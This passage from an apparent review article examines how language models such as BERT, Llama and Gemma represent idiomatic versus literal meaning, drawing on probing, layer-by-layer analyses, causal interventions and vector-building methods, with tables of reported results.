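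They used the same 1,205 sentences from VNC-Tokens as Salton and colleagues, about 62% of them idiomatic, and averaged the word vectors in each sentence, taking BERT's from its final layer. Then they divided the 28 expressions by verb. The 21 training expressions share their verbs with one another, as "make face" and "make scene" do. The seven test expressions have verbs that occur in no other expression: "hold fire", "have word", "take heart", "kick heel", "see star", "cut figure" and "find foot". The classifier therefore couldn't succeed by learning that a particular verb usually goes with idiomatic use. As a check, they also drew seven test expressions at random, many times over, without regard to verbs. Each AUC below is an average over 50 training runs:

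| Vectors | GloVe, new verbs | GloVe, random split | BERT, new verbs | BERT, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.852 |
| Length scrambled | 0.745 | 0.769 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Direction scrambled | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| Both scrambled | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Scrambling the vectors' length made almost no difference, while scrambling their direction reduced every score to chance. The similarity probes use cosine, which ignores length, but given this result, that is probably not why they fail to find idiomatic meaning. For BERT, holding out the verbs lowered the score by only about one point, so most of its success on new expressions doesn't come from familiar verbs.

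Even so, idiomatic sentences did have slightly shorter vectors. The correlation between vector length and the idiomatic label was −0.18 for both GloVe and BERT. If the lengths in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, ranking the sentences by length would give an AUC of about 0.60, yet length didn't help the classifier. Klubička and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be too weak for their method to detect, or that the imbalanced data may explain the result, but they leave the question open. The correlation could also be a side effect of sentence length, since averaging over more words tends to give a shorter vector and VNC-Tokens doesn't control for the number of words. In that case it would reveal little about idioms and might not hold for new expressions.

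### Deleting half of the coordinates

Since the information seemed to be in the coordinates, the researchers deleted half of them and retrained the classifier, then did the same with the other half. Their results contain a puzzle:

| Row label in the paper | GloVe, new verbs | GloVe, random split | BERT, new verbs | BERT, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.852 |
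| First half deleted | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.867 | 0.858 |
| Second half deleted | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.814 | 0.837 |

According to the row labels in the results from Klubička and colleagues, BERT's vectors work better without their first 384 coordinates, so the second half must be more useful. But they conclude the opposite, that both models tend to store idiomatic information in the first half and that the second half makes the vectors worse. Their conclusion would follow if the labels named the half that was kept. However, the paper describes the rows as deletions, and nothing in it shows whether the labels or the conclusion is wrong. The 2024 survey by Miletić and Schulte im Walde repeats the conclusion that the information is in the first half.

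Where in the vector the information is held matters little, because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. Someone could shuffle BERT's 768 positions, rearrange its weights to match, and get a model that makes exactly the same predictions. A difference between the two halves of one trained model's vectors is therefore unlikely to carry over to another model.

On the random split, the two halves of BERT's vector scored 0.858 and 0.837, against 0.852 for the whole vector. Since either half does nearly as well as the whole, the information must be spread over many coordinates, or at least repeated in both halves. This is more informative than the small gains from deletion. Those gains may arise because a classifier with half as many inputs has fewer weights to fit, which helps when there are so few training sentences.

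Klubička and colleagues have doubts about the data. GloVe's score of 0.75 puzzled them, because an average of static vectors contains nothing about word order or how words relate. If detecting idioms were like detecting swapped words, GloVe should have scored much lower. They note that the dataset is about a hundred times smaller than standard probing datasets and covers only fairly common verb-noun expressions. It also contains typos, some labels that look wrong, and literary words for which GloVe has no vector. They limit their findings to this dataset and call for tests on others. They also call for tests on the vectors of individual words, because averaging a whole sentence may dilute any signal in the vector's length.

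### A single direction for figurative use

Information spread over every coordinate of a vector can still lie along one direction, just as a diagonal line on a map runs both north and east. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, found such a direction in four generative models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. They started from concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive, which is high for "apple" and low for "justice". Figurative uses tend to make a concrete noun abstract, as with "window" in "a small window of opportunity".

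To find the direction, they gave each model Wikipedia sentences and asked how concrete a certain noun was in each. They recorded the vector at the end of the question, averaged these vectors separately for 2,256 sentences with concrete nouns and 2,116 with abstract ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a difference vector at each layer:

w = (average for concrete nouns) − (average for abstract nouns)

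Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, then extracted the single direction that best summarises the differences across all layers. The researchers used no idiom labels to build this direction.

For idioms, they took the noun's vector from layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how far it extended along this direction, which reduces 4,096 coordinates to one number. That number separated idiomatic from literal uses in MAGPIE with an AUC of 0.952. A classifier trained on MAGPIE labels using all the last layer's coordinates reached 0.985. On EPIE, another collection of English idioms, the scores were 0.953 and 0.992.

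The direction comes from ordinary sentences, so memorised idiom labels can't explain its success. It may still benefit from differences between the nouns, and Ghosh and Jiang don't report how well it works on each noun without its sentence. They also acknowledge that it may reflect other properties correlated with concreteness, and that abstract and figurative are not the same. A "square root" is more abstract than the root of a tree, but it isn't a figure of speech. One number per noun also can't encode what an idiom means. A "window" of opportunity and a "roof" on salaries would both count as abstract, though the first means a limited chance and the second an upper limit.

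### From layer to layer in BERT

In BERT, information about idiomatic use appears within the first few layers. When Tan and Jiang ran their MAGPIE test on every layer, the classifier recognised 1,336 of the literal sentences after the fourth layer and 1,346 after the twelfth, so almost all the gain from context came by layer 4.

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher found a slower rise and then a decline when they applied their topic tests to every layer of BERT and RoBERTa. Both models have twelve layers. The table shows the AUC for some of them:

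| Layer | BERT, same topic | BERT, other topics | RoBERTa, same topic | RoBERTa, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.790 | 0.692 | 0.814 | 0.681 |
| 3 | 0.815 | 0.701 | 0.857 | 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.847 | 0.749 | 0.878 | 0.764 |
| 8 | 0.861 | 0.771 | 0.888 | 0.782 |
| 10 | 0.857 | 0.761 | 0.893 | 0.788 |
| 12 | 0.841 | 0.729 | 0.877 | 0.752 |

BERT does best at layer 8 and RoBERTa at layer 10, but the peaks are broad. BERT's scores on other topics stay within about a point of each other from layer 6 to layer 10. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher attribute the drop at the end to the last layers being specialised for both models' training task, predicting hidden words. The two studies' different curves don't contradict each other, because Tan and Jiang used only the vectors of the expression, while Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher averaged over the whole sentence and had the same expressions in training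 and test.

The layers that help distinguish literal from idiomatic use help less with meaning. In Tan and Jiang's paraphrase rankings, the later layers did little for idioms. Scores changed especially little across layers for 158 idioms whose correct paraphrase was another idiom, such as "piece of cake" for "as easy as beans get". The first four layers thus add much information about how an expression is used without bringing its vector much closer to that of its paraphrase.

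### Two small models with opposite profiles

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of two generative models with about a billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-1B. They used 20 idiomatic sentences, with expressions like "bite the bullet", and 20 conventional ones, such as "the dog is outside". At each layer they averaged the word vectors in a sentence and kept the 15 coordinates that contributed most to the variation among the 40 sentences. They then trained a linear classifier on 32 sentences and tested it on the other eight, repeating this with different splits until every sentence had been tested once.

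In Llama, accuracy rose steeply from the early to the middle layers and peaked at 0.975 between layers 12 and 16, at the end of the network. In Gemma, it was highest at the input (0.85) and generally declined to near chance at the final layer. Shuffling the labels showed that both peaks were better than chance. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that models of equal size can organise linguistic information in fundamentally different ways.

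The evidence for this contrast is thin. With 40 sentences, each answer changes accuracy by 2.5 points, and the peaks correspond to 39 and 34 correct answers. The two groups also contain different expressions and different words, so separating them is easier than telling apart two uses of "spill the beans". Gemma's result at the input, where the model has not yet combined any word with its neighbours, shows how much the words alone can reveal.

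Keeping only 15 coordinates may also explain some of the difference. Llama's vectors have 2,048 coordinates and Gemma's have 1,152, and those that vary most needn't be those that separate idioms from other sentences. The classifier would fail at Gemma's last layer if the information had moved to coordinates the researchers left out. Both models read the same sentences, so the words should provide about as much information at Llama's input as at Gemma's, yet the classifier found little at Llama's. Repeating the test with all the coordinates, or with several random choices of 15, would show how much the selection matters.

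Bollepally and colleagues also measured the distance between the average vectors of the two groups of sentences. In Llama, the distance grew early and was largest at the final layer, in line with the classifier. In Gemma, it grew until layer 25, while the classifier was getting worse, and then fell sharply at the final output. The researchers explain this mismatch by noting that two groups with distant averages can still overlap if their members are widely scattered. Distances also grow when all the vectors get longer.

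### Why the best layer differs

Other studies found different patterns across layers. In translation models, *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) reports that classifiers for unseen expressions improved up to the top layer. Ghosh and Jiang found that a trained classifier could distinguish literal and figurative nouns from about layer 2 onwards in all four of their generative models, but the single direction worked well, with an AUC of about 0.90, only from the middle layers to the end. One of the four models was Gemma 2, an older and larger relative of the model in which Bollepally and colleagues saw the information fade. Gomes also found that the representation of "piece of cake" had moved towards that of "easy" by the fourth layer of a smaller Gemma 2.

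Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by the best layer. A classifier does best where the information is easiest to extract, which can be well after the layer that first added it. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, classifier performance peaked at layers 12 to 16, but when Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the model in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, they traced its retrieval of the idiomatic reading to layers 0 to 3.

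The best layer to use can also depend on the model and on whether the phrase appears in a sentence. The survey by Miletić and Schulte im Walde describes experiments by Yu and Ettinger (2020) on the similarity of ordinary phrases. Without a surrounding sentence, early layers worked best in RoBERTa, middle layers in BERT and late layers in DistilBERT. When the phrases appeared in sentences, the middle layers were generally best in all three models. The survey also cites evidence that models complete memorised idioms in later layers than other phrases, so a single layer may not suit both familiar and rare idioms.

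Most of the studies covered by one survey found lower layers better, but there were exceptions, and the survey recommends tuning the choice of layer for each task. He et al. designed their similarity probes to work without locating idiomaticity in any particular part of a model, because they expected that such findings might not generalise to other architectures. The best layer in BERT is a poor guide to the best layer in Llama or Gemma, because these models have different depths, use only the words to the left as context, and use their last layers to prepare to predict the next word instead of a hidden one.

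## Does a model use this information when it processes text?

A classifier probe shows that a researcher can extract information from a model's vectors, but the model may never use that information. Suppose a vector has three coordinates, the third is 1 for idiomatic uses and 0 for literal ones, and the next layer computes only 2x₁ − x₂. A probe that reads the third coordinate will always classify the use correctly, but changing that coordinate from 1 to 0 won't affect anything the model does afterwards.

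Something similar could easily happen in BERT. Its vectors may encode how oddly a phrase fits its sentence, whether or not any later layer uses that information.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can look at its output, for instance whether it translates an idiom sensibly, or at its attention weights, which set how much of each word's vector goes into the vectors of other words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that researchers have to intervene on a component to establish that it drives the output. Early studies instead treated attention weights as explanations of the output.

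An intervention changes one part of the network while it processes a sentence and measures the difference:

effect = F(õ) − F(o)

Here o is the part's normal output, õ is the value that replaces it, and F is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the probability of a word. In a knockout, õ is zero or the part's average output over many sentences. In activation patching, õ comes from running the model on a different sentence. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this test the gold standard for locating what matters in a model, though it takes a lot of computation.

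### Idioms translated word for word

Translation is a demanding test because the output usually has to reflect either the idiomatic or the literal reading. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied seven models that translate from English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish. Each has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation piece by piece. The models translated about 37,000 MAGPIE sentences containing 1,482 idioms.

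MAGPIE has no reference translations, so the researchers labelled the output automatically. A translation counted as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's keywords, usually a noun, and as a paraphrase otherwise. One speaker of each target language checked 350 translations. They agreed with the label for 75–88% of the paraphrased figurative uses and 89–100% of the literal uses translated word for word.

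The models translated 76–82% of figurative uses word for word, depending on the language, compared with 91–95% of literal uses. Some word-for-word translations of idioms will be correct, because the target language may have the same idiom, as Italian does for "break the ice". Nobody checked whether the paraphrases had the right meaning, and some will be wrong. The models are small specialised systems from 2020, so the rates may not apply to current general-purpose models.

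The models still clearly leaned towards literal translation, although their encoders' vectors contained enough information for a classifier to recognise figurative uses of unfamiliar expressions. The decoder may not use this information, or the model may never have learned a suitable translation. Someone who realises that "see eye to eye" is figurative still has to know that it means "agree".

### Attention within idioms

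Dankers and colleagues also compared attention in figurative uses that the models paraphrased with attention in literal uses that they translated word for word. In the figurative uses, the words of the expression attended more to one another and less to the rest of the sentence. When translating an idiom's noun, the decoder attended less to the English noun and more to the end-of-sentence marker. The researchers suggest that the decoder then takes little from the encoder and produces the paraphrase largely from its own memory.

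The researchers found the same patterns in all seven languages. The patterns also held for expressions in their standard form, for expressions that occur in both senses, and when the researchers controlled for the number of word pieces in the expression.

The reduced attention to context is surprising, since context distinguishes a figurative "at sea" from a literal one. To check whether the reduced attention mattered, the researchers blocked all attention to one noun and measured how much the other words' vectors changed. Compared with literal uses, blocking a noun in the surrounding sentence changed the expression's vectors less in figurative uses, while blocking a noun inside the expression changed the vectors of its other words more.

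In *How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?*, Tian, James and Son (2023) found something similar in BERT, multilingual BERT and DistilBERT. For each of 838 English idioms, they wrote a sentence with the idiom, a version with its meaning spelled out, and two unrelated sentences that use one of its words literally. In every layer of all three models, a word such as "bush" received less attention from the rest of the sentence in "beat around the bush" than in a sentence about a garden. Its vector also moved away from the vectors of its literal uses, especially in BERT's deeper layers.

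The attention result may partly reflect sentence length. Each position's attention weights add up to 1, so a word in a longer sentence tends to receive less attention on average, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

Tian and colleagues also report that idiom sentences are closer to their spelled-out versions than to other spelled-out sentences. But a pair such as "I'm feeling under the weather today" and "I'm feeling unwell today" shares most of its words. The researchers also compared the sentences position by position, which favours pairs that begin the same way. They didn't intervene in the models, so their results show that BERT processes idioms differently but not that the difference affects its predictions.

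### Removing the information

To test whether the translation models use what a classifier can find, Dankers and colleagues removed it, using a method called amnesic probing that Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained a linear classifier to separate the figurative uses that a model would paraphrase from those it would translate word for word. If w is the classifier's weight vector, the following step deletes everything in a vector x that the classifier relies on:

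x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

For example, if x is (3, 4, 0) and w is (0, 2, 0), then x′ is (3, 0, 0). The inner product of w and x′ is always 0, so the classifier now gives every vector the same answer. The information may also lie along other directions, so the researchers trained a new classifier on the changed vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until they had used 50 classifiers.

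They applied this to the idioms' vectors in sentences that the models had paraphrased. Many translations became literal. For "we don't see eye to eye", the Dutch model had correctly written that the two don't agree, and after the intervention it wrote "geen oog tegen oog", roughly "no eye against eye". As a control, the researchers used the same method to delete information about how frequent the expression's words are:

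| Target language | Paraphrases that became literal, idiom information removed | Paraphrases that became literal, frequency information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36% | 34% |
| German | 33% | 33% |
| Swedish | 27% | 27% |
| Danish | 32% | 27% |
| French | 37% | 30% |
| Italian | 39% | 34% |
| Spanish | 40% | 30% |

After the intervention, attention within the expression fell and attention to the context rose, as in literal uses. Dankers and colleagues take this as confirmation that the attention patterns and the paraphrases are causally linked. But the control weakens this conclusion, because removing frequency information worked almost as well on average (31% against 35%) and equally well in German and Swedish. Most of the effect may therefore come from damaging the vectors in any way, which would return a fragile paraphrase to the literal default. However, the control isn't entirely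 neutral, because word frequency may help a model recognise particular idioms.

At least 60% of the paraphrases survived in every language. The models must therefore also rely on something that 50 linear classifiers didn't capture.

### Recalling the last word of an idiom

Generative models learn to predict the next word, so next-word prediction is a natural place to look for stored idioms. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, compiled IDIOMEM, a set of 814 English idioms whose last word a model should be able to predict only if it has memorised the phrase. For example, "make a mountain out of a" should be followed by "molehill". They excluded idioms of fewer than four words, those whose ending other models could predict from part of the phrase, and those whose last word closely resembles an earlier one, such as "boys will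 be boys".

GPT-2 medium completed 45% of the idioms, and GPT-2 large completed 48%. When the last word was hidden, BERT-base completed 28% and BERT-large completed 38%.

Haviv and colleagues followed predictions through the network by applying the model's final step, which turns a vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, to the vectors of earlier layers. Predictions for memorised idioms developed in two phases. In the lower layers, the correct word rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top, while its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose steeply to more than 0.6 on average. For idioms that a model completed wrongly and for ordinary text from Wikipedia, the final probability of the predicted word was around 0.2, and the two phases were much less distinct.

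An intervention on medium GPT-2 supported this account. The researchers tested the model on 100 memorised idioms while switching off most of the contribution of the feed-forward networks (the small networks that follow attention in each layer), in up to three consecutive layers at a time. The effect fell sharply over the first ten layers, and switching the networks off in upper layers rarely changed the predicted word. Doing so in the first layer changed every prediction, but that layer may be necessary for any sentence, with or without an idiom.

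The experiment tests memory for wording, so a model could complete "make a mountain out of a molehill" even if its vectors did not reflect that the phrase is about exaggeration. Haviv and colleagues also found the same two phases when GPT-2 completed memorised facts, so the process is not specific to idioms.

### Two readings at once

Oh and colleagues tested whether an idiom's meaning affects which word a model predicts next. They put 245 idioms with plausible literal readings into unfinished sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model continues with "old" or "sick", it is using the idiomatic meaning, and if it continues with "angry", it is using the literal one. For each idiom, they used a larger model to pick 20 next words that fit the idiomatic reading and 20 that fit the literal one, then added up the probabilities that the model under test gave to each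 set.

They mainly studied Llama-3.2-1B. Knocking out attention at the idiom's words in layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at 0) lowered the idiomatic score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Knockouts from layer 4 onwards had almost no effect. In layer 1, the same knockout had a much smaller effect on sentences that stated either meaning in plain words, so the early layers seem to do some processing specific to idioms.

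The researchers then ran the test in reverse. They took the activity of the early feed-forward networks and 20 selected attention heads (the parallel attention computations within each layer) from the idiom sentence and inserted it into the literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". The idiomatic score rose by 0.17 on average and the literal score fell by 0.29, while inserting the activity of random heads had no effect. The standard deviations were about 0.5 and 0.6, so the effect must have varied widely across idioms.

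Patching at different positions revealed two routes to the prediction. The idiomatic reading passes largely through the word after the idiom, "because", in the middle layers, while the literal reading goes mostly straight from the idiom's words to the end of the sentence. Oh and colleagues found the same two routes in a larger Llama model and two Qwen models.

They also placed a disambiguating sentence before the idiom. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests kicking a container. Even after the literal context, knocking out layer 1 lowered the idiomatic score by up to 0.33, so the model had still retrieved the idiomatic meaning to some extent. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then moved the prediction towards the literal reading. The researchers kept only the cases where the context had shifted the model towards the correct reading,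 so the results don't show how often context has this effect.

### "Idiom heads" in Gemma 2

Gomes tried to identify the circuit that gives an idiom its meaning in Gemma 2, that is, every connection between words that the model needs to do this. For "That was a piece of cake", Gomes first ran the model on an altered sentence, such as "That was a slice of cake", then went through the connections between attention heads and word positions one at a time, replacing each signal with the one from the altered sentence. A connection stayed in the circuit if replacing it changed the cosine similarity between the last word's vector and that of "That was easy" by more than a threshold, usually between 0.004 and 0.008. Gomes repeated this with four altered versions of each idiom and merged the results.

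In the circuit for "piece of cake", information passes between the words in layers 0 to 2, before the vector moves towards the idiomatic meaning. Nearly all the processing happens at the last word, "cake", which makes sense because "a piece of" could continue in many ways.

Gomes calls heads that recur across idioms "idiom heads". The clearest case is head 0 in layer 2. Patching it lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of the eight idioms, including "kicked the bucket", "hit the sack" and "under the weather", but the head played no role in "a piece of cake" or "rocket science". Of the 20 heads that Oh and colleagues selected in Llama, 19 are also in the first five layers.

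Gomes tested only eight idioms and compared them only with altered versions, not with ordinary phrases such as "kicked the ball", so head 0 may simply link verbs with nouns that often follow them. Some of Gomes's measurements suggest that the matching is loose. The head's match score between "bucket" and "kicked" was 72, and replacing "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail" only lowered it to 66 on average. A mixed pair such as "boat" and "kicked" scored only 18. Gomes concludes that the head has no general direction for idioms and recognises each one separately.

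The circuit also explains only how the model builds a vector in layer 4 or 5, because Gomes measured similarity there and not the model's output. Oh and colleagues provide the evidence that later predictions depend on this kind of processing.

### Choosing a reading from context

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, tested how often language models use context to choose the right reading. In MAGPIE, literal uses often change the form of an expression ("the bucket was kicked"), so a model can recognize them without using the context. DICE therefore uses 402 expressions that have exactly the same form in both senses, in 1,033 literal and 1,033 figurative sentences. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences and linguists checked them, while the figurative ones come from existing collections. The models had to answer "literal" or "figurative".

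Besides accuracy, the researchers reported strict consistency, the share of expressions for which a model got every sentence right. Its scores look bad next to the accuracies, but some of the drop is arithmetic. An expression has 5.1 sentences on average, so a model that is right 88.45% of the time and makes errors at random would get all of them right for only about 0.8845^5.1, or 53%, of expressions. The last column below does this calculation for each model:

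| Model | Accuracy | Strict consistency | Expected with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 88.5% | 60.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 48.6% | 42% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 76.9% | 33.8% | 26% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 69.6% | 21.8% | 16% |

All four models are more consistent than they would be if their errors were random. The drop doesn't by itself support Mi and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on shallow heuristics. The scores also depended on how the researchers worded the question, which is better evidence for that conclusion. Across three equivalent wordings, GPT-4o's strict consistency had a standard deviation of nearly 10 points.

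Newer models still have trouble with literal uses. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, tested nine models on 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, not including English. Each question showed an idiom in a sentence or a short dialogue and offered four meanings, so guessing would score 25%. These are some of the accuracies:

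| Model | Chinese, Japanese and Russian: figurative | Same languages: literal | 12 low-resource languages: figurative | Same languages: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 35.2% | 86.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 40.2% | 94.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 96.9% | 43.8% | 76.4% | 53.3% |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 79.4% | 67.0% | 35.7% | 60.1% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have learned what the idioms mean, since they gave the correct figurative meaning 89% and 95% of the time when asked for it without context. They go wrong by giving that meaning when the context calls for the literal one. When offered both meanings without context, Gemini chose the figurative one more often than the literal one by 79 points.

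Some of the literal questions may be unfair, because the researchers wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues and then reused them for the sentences. But native speakers averaged 94% on a sample from nine of the languages, while the best proprietary model for each language averaged 81%. In Russian, native speakers scored 99% and the best proprietary model scored 65%. Both proprietary models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

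Almheiri and colleagues also added a direction associated with either recall or reasoning to the vectors of two small open models. Accuracy rose by less than one point on average. The researchers had picked the best of at least 15 layers for each language and task, so gains this small could be due to chance.

### Is the meaning outside the averaged vector?

In the similarity probes, an idiom's vector usually stays too close to the literal meanings of its words. GPT-5.2 and Gemini make the opposite error, choosing the idiomatic reading even when the context rules it out. A poor similarity score is therefore a bad predictor of whether a large generative model will misread idioms, though it would have correctly predicted the errors of the translation models, which are mostly literal.

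The two sets of results are compatible, partly because they come from different models and partly because a model's output can depend on information that averaging hides. Oh and colleagues found that the idiomatic reading of "kick the bucket" affects the prediction largely through the next word, "because", while the idiom's own words still represent the literal reading. Similarity probes average the vectors of exactly those words, so LLaMA 2 could score weakly on similarity and still use the idiomatic meaning well. To test this, researchers could ask LLaMA 2 to explain the 280 compounds and compare the vector at the word after each compound with that of its paraphrase.

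Search experiments provide similar evidence. The embedding models that Golan Hashiloni and colleagues tested generally did better with an instruction and a vector for the expression alone, and GritLM-7B's score rose from 14% to 57%. The gain came without retraining, so the first vector had left out information that the model could supply. Some of the gain may come from matching the words of the expression, though.

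Good performance on a task that requires an idiom's meaning can show that a model has learned that meaning, but averaged vectors may still represent it badly.

Even the broader claim remains open for BERT. It completed 28–38% of the IDIOMEM idioms, which shows only that it has memorized their wording, and it ranked paraphrases poorly in Tan and Jiang's experiment. None of these experiments tested ELMo. The sentences that Oh and colleagues used would suit BERT well, because it can fill in a hidden word after "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Comparing the probabilities of "sick" and "angry" there would test whether BERT uses the idiomatic meaning, without an averaged vector.

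## Can a different way of building or training the vectors fix the weakness?

Similarity probes average the vectors of an idiom's words, and the result is usually too close to the literal meaning. Researchers have tried several repairs, and which ones work is evidence about the cause. If BERT has learned an idiom's meaning but averaging hides it, combining the same vectors differently should recover it. If BERT never learned the meaning, it has to come from example sentences, dictionary definitions or paraphrases. A repair can also work by removing the misleading literal words without adding the idiomatic meaning.

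### Joining the vectors instead of averaging them

The simplest fix leaves BERT unchanged and joins the vectors of the word pieces end to end instead of averaging them. Averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is also the average of many other pairs. Joining them gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which preserves both vectors. Garcia and colleagues tried this on 273 English sentences in which the compound has as many pieces as its synonym. For the BERT-type models, joining the vectors raised the correlation on the word-by-word probe by about 0.06 on average in naturalistic sentences.

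Such a small gain suggests that averaging isn't the main fault, but joining the vectors is a weak test of this. If all the piece vectors have the same length, the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the cosines at each position. So if each word is a single piece, comparing "wet blanket" with "damp cloak" means comparing "wet" with "damp" and "blanket" with "cloak", which still favours the literal substitute. Joining also can't compare "grey matter" with "brain", because they have different numbers of pieces.

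The choice of vectors matters more in newer embedding models. In search experiments by Golan Hashiloni and colleagues, most of these models did better when they used only the expression's own vectors.

General changes to BERT's training have helped little. SpanBERT, which learns by filling in missing runs of neighbouring words instead of single words, beat BERT by at most 2.2 percentage points at judging the similarity of phrases in context, according to Miletić and Schulte im Walde. They also report that Yu and Ettinger (2021) saw only minor improvements after fine-tuning models on sentence pairs with many words in common, which should discourage reliance on word overlap.

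### One learned vector for each compound

BERT's table of input vectors has an entry for each word piece but none for a whole expression such as "wet blanket". Researchers can add one, much as Cordeiro and colleagues did for static embeddings. It is hard to find the right numbers for the new entry without retraining BERT from scratch.

Schick and Schütze (2019), in *BERTRAM*, worked out a way to do this for rare words. Their program first builds a rough vector from the word's spelling, by averaging learned vectors for the letter sequences it contains. It then takes a sentence with the word in it, hides the word behind BERT's marker, and puts the spelling vector and a colon at the front, like the start of a dictionary entry. BERT processes this sequence, and the program converts BERT's final vector at the hidden position into an input vector. With several sentences, it repeats this for each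 and combines the results:

v = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + … + ρₘvₘ

Here vᵢ is the vector from sentence i. The weights ρᵢ add up to 1, and an attention layer sets them higher for more informative sentences.

The program learns from frequent words, which already have good entries in BERT's table. It computes a vector v for each word, and training reduces the squared distance ‖e − v‖² between v and the word's real entry e. BERT's own weights stay frozen. On a test of rare words, this raised BERT's mean reciprocal rank from 0.112 to 0.269.

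Idioms, like rare words, appear infrequently in BERT's training data. Phelps (2022), in *drsphelps at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, calculated that the words in one dataset's idioms occur as part of those idioms only 4.9% of the time on average. BERT therefore learns the words in an idiom such as "wet blanket" mostly from their other uses.

Garcia and colleagues used BERTRAM to give each compound a single vector, learned from up to 500 contexts, and inserted these vectors into multilingual BERT. The table shows the correlations with human scores before and after:

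| Probe | Expected | English, naturalistic | English, neutral | Portuguese, naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | about 0 | 0.67 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.22 |
| Single-word | positive | 0.32 → 0.45 | not significant → 0.31 | not significant → 0.21 |
| Word-by-word | clearly positive | 0.21 → 0.39 | not significant → 0.26 | not significant → 0.22 |

All nine correlations moved in the right direction. In English, the word-by-word correlation also became higher than the synonym correlation, which is true of none of the five unmodified models.

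The drop in the synonym probe's correlation is less convincing than the rise in the word-by-word correlation. Once "music journalist" has its own vector, it no longer shares a piece with "music reporter", so literal compounds lose an advantage they had over idiomatic ones. Giving each compound a random vector would probably lower the synonym correlation too. But random vectors wouldn't raise the word-by-word correlation, because the rise requires literal compounds to lie closer to their substitutes than idiomatic compounds do. The learned vectors must therefore reflect something about how people use each compound.

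That information came from the example sentences, where BERT had to infer the hidden compound's meaning from the words around it. The experiment shows that BERT can work out part of a compound's meaning from many contexts at once, but not that the unmodified BERT already had this meaning and averaging hid it. The method needs hundreds of sentences per compound and a BERTRAM model for each language, and the correlations are still modest.

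### How much does a random vector help?

Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues (2021) ran the comparison with random vectors on a different test in *AStitchInLanguageModels*. They collected 4,558 English and 1,872 Portuguese examples of compounds in real text and labelled the sense of each. For "gold mine", the examples include search data that is valuable to marketers, an accident at an actual mine and a restaurant called The Gold Mine. Language experts then wrote a short paraphrase for each sense.

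Their similarity test uses three versions of a sentence: the original E, a version E_c with the correct paraphrase, and a version E_i with an incorrect one. A model should satisfy

sim(E, E_c) = 1

sim(E, E_i) = sim(E_c, E_i)

In a sentence about someone who fears that a treatment will make them a guinea pig, the correct paraphrase of the idiom is "test subject" and an incorrect one is "pig". If a model gives the "test subject" and "pig" sentences a similarity of 0.70, it should also give the "guinea pig" and "pig" sentences 0.70. A score of 0.90 would mean that the model represents the person partly as a pig. Because the target is the model's own similarity for two sentences without the idiom, nobody has to rate how similar the idiomatic sentences are.

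A model could satisfy both equations by giving every pair a similarity of 1. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in ordinary sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's similarities and the targets. These are the scores on the idiom sentences alone, for versions of BERT that had all had training on ordinary sentence similarity:

| Version of BERT | English | Portuguese |
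|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word pieces | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| One random vector per expression | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| One vector per expression, after further training on news text | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| Ordinary word pieces, fine-tuned on idiom sentences and paraphrases | 0.627 | 0.312 |
| One vector per expression, fine-tuned in the same way | 0.611 | 0.379 |

A random vector contains nothing about an idiom's meaning, yet it accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement from 0.219 to 0.459 in English and a little under half of the improvement in Portuguese. Removing the literal words helps because BERT then has to rely on the rest of the sentence. A better score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what an idiom means.

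The highest English score came from BERT with ordinary word pieces, after fine-tuning. So splitting an idiom into pieces doesn't prevent the sentence vector from reflecting its meaning. But the fine-tuning data included a few examples of the test expressions with their paraphrases, from which the model may have learned their meanings.

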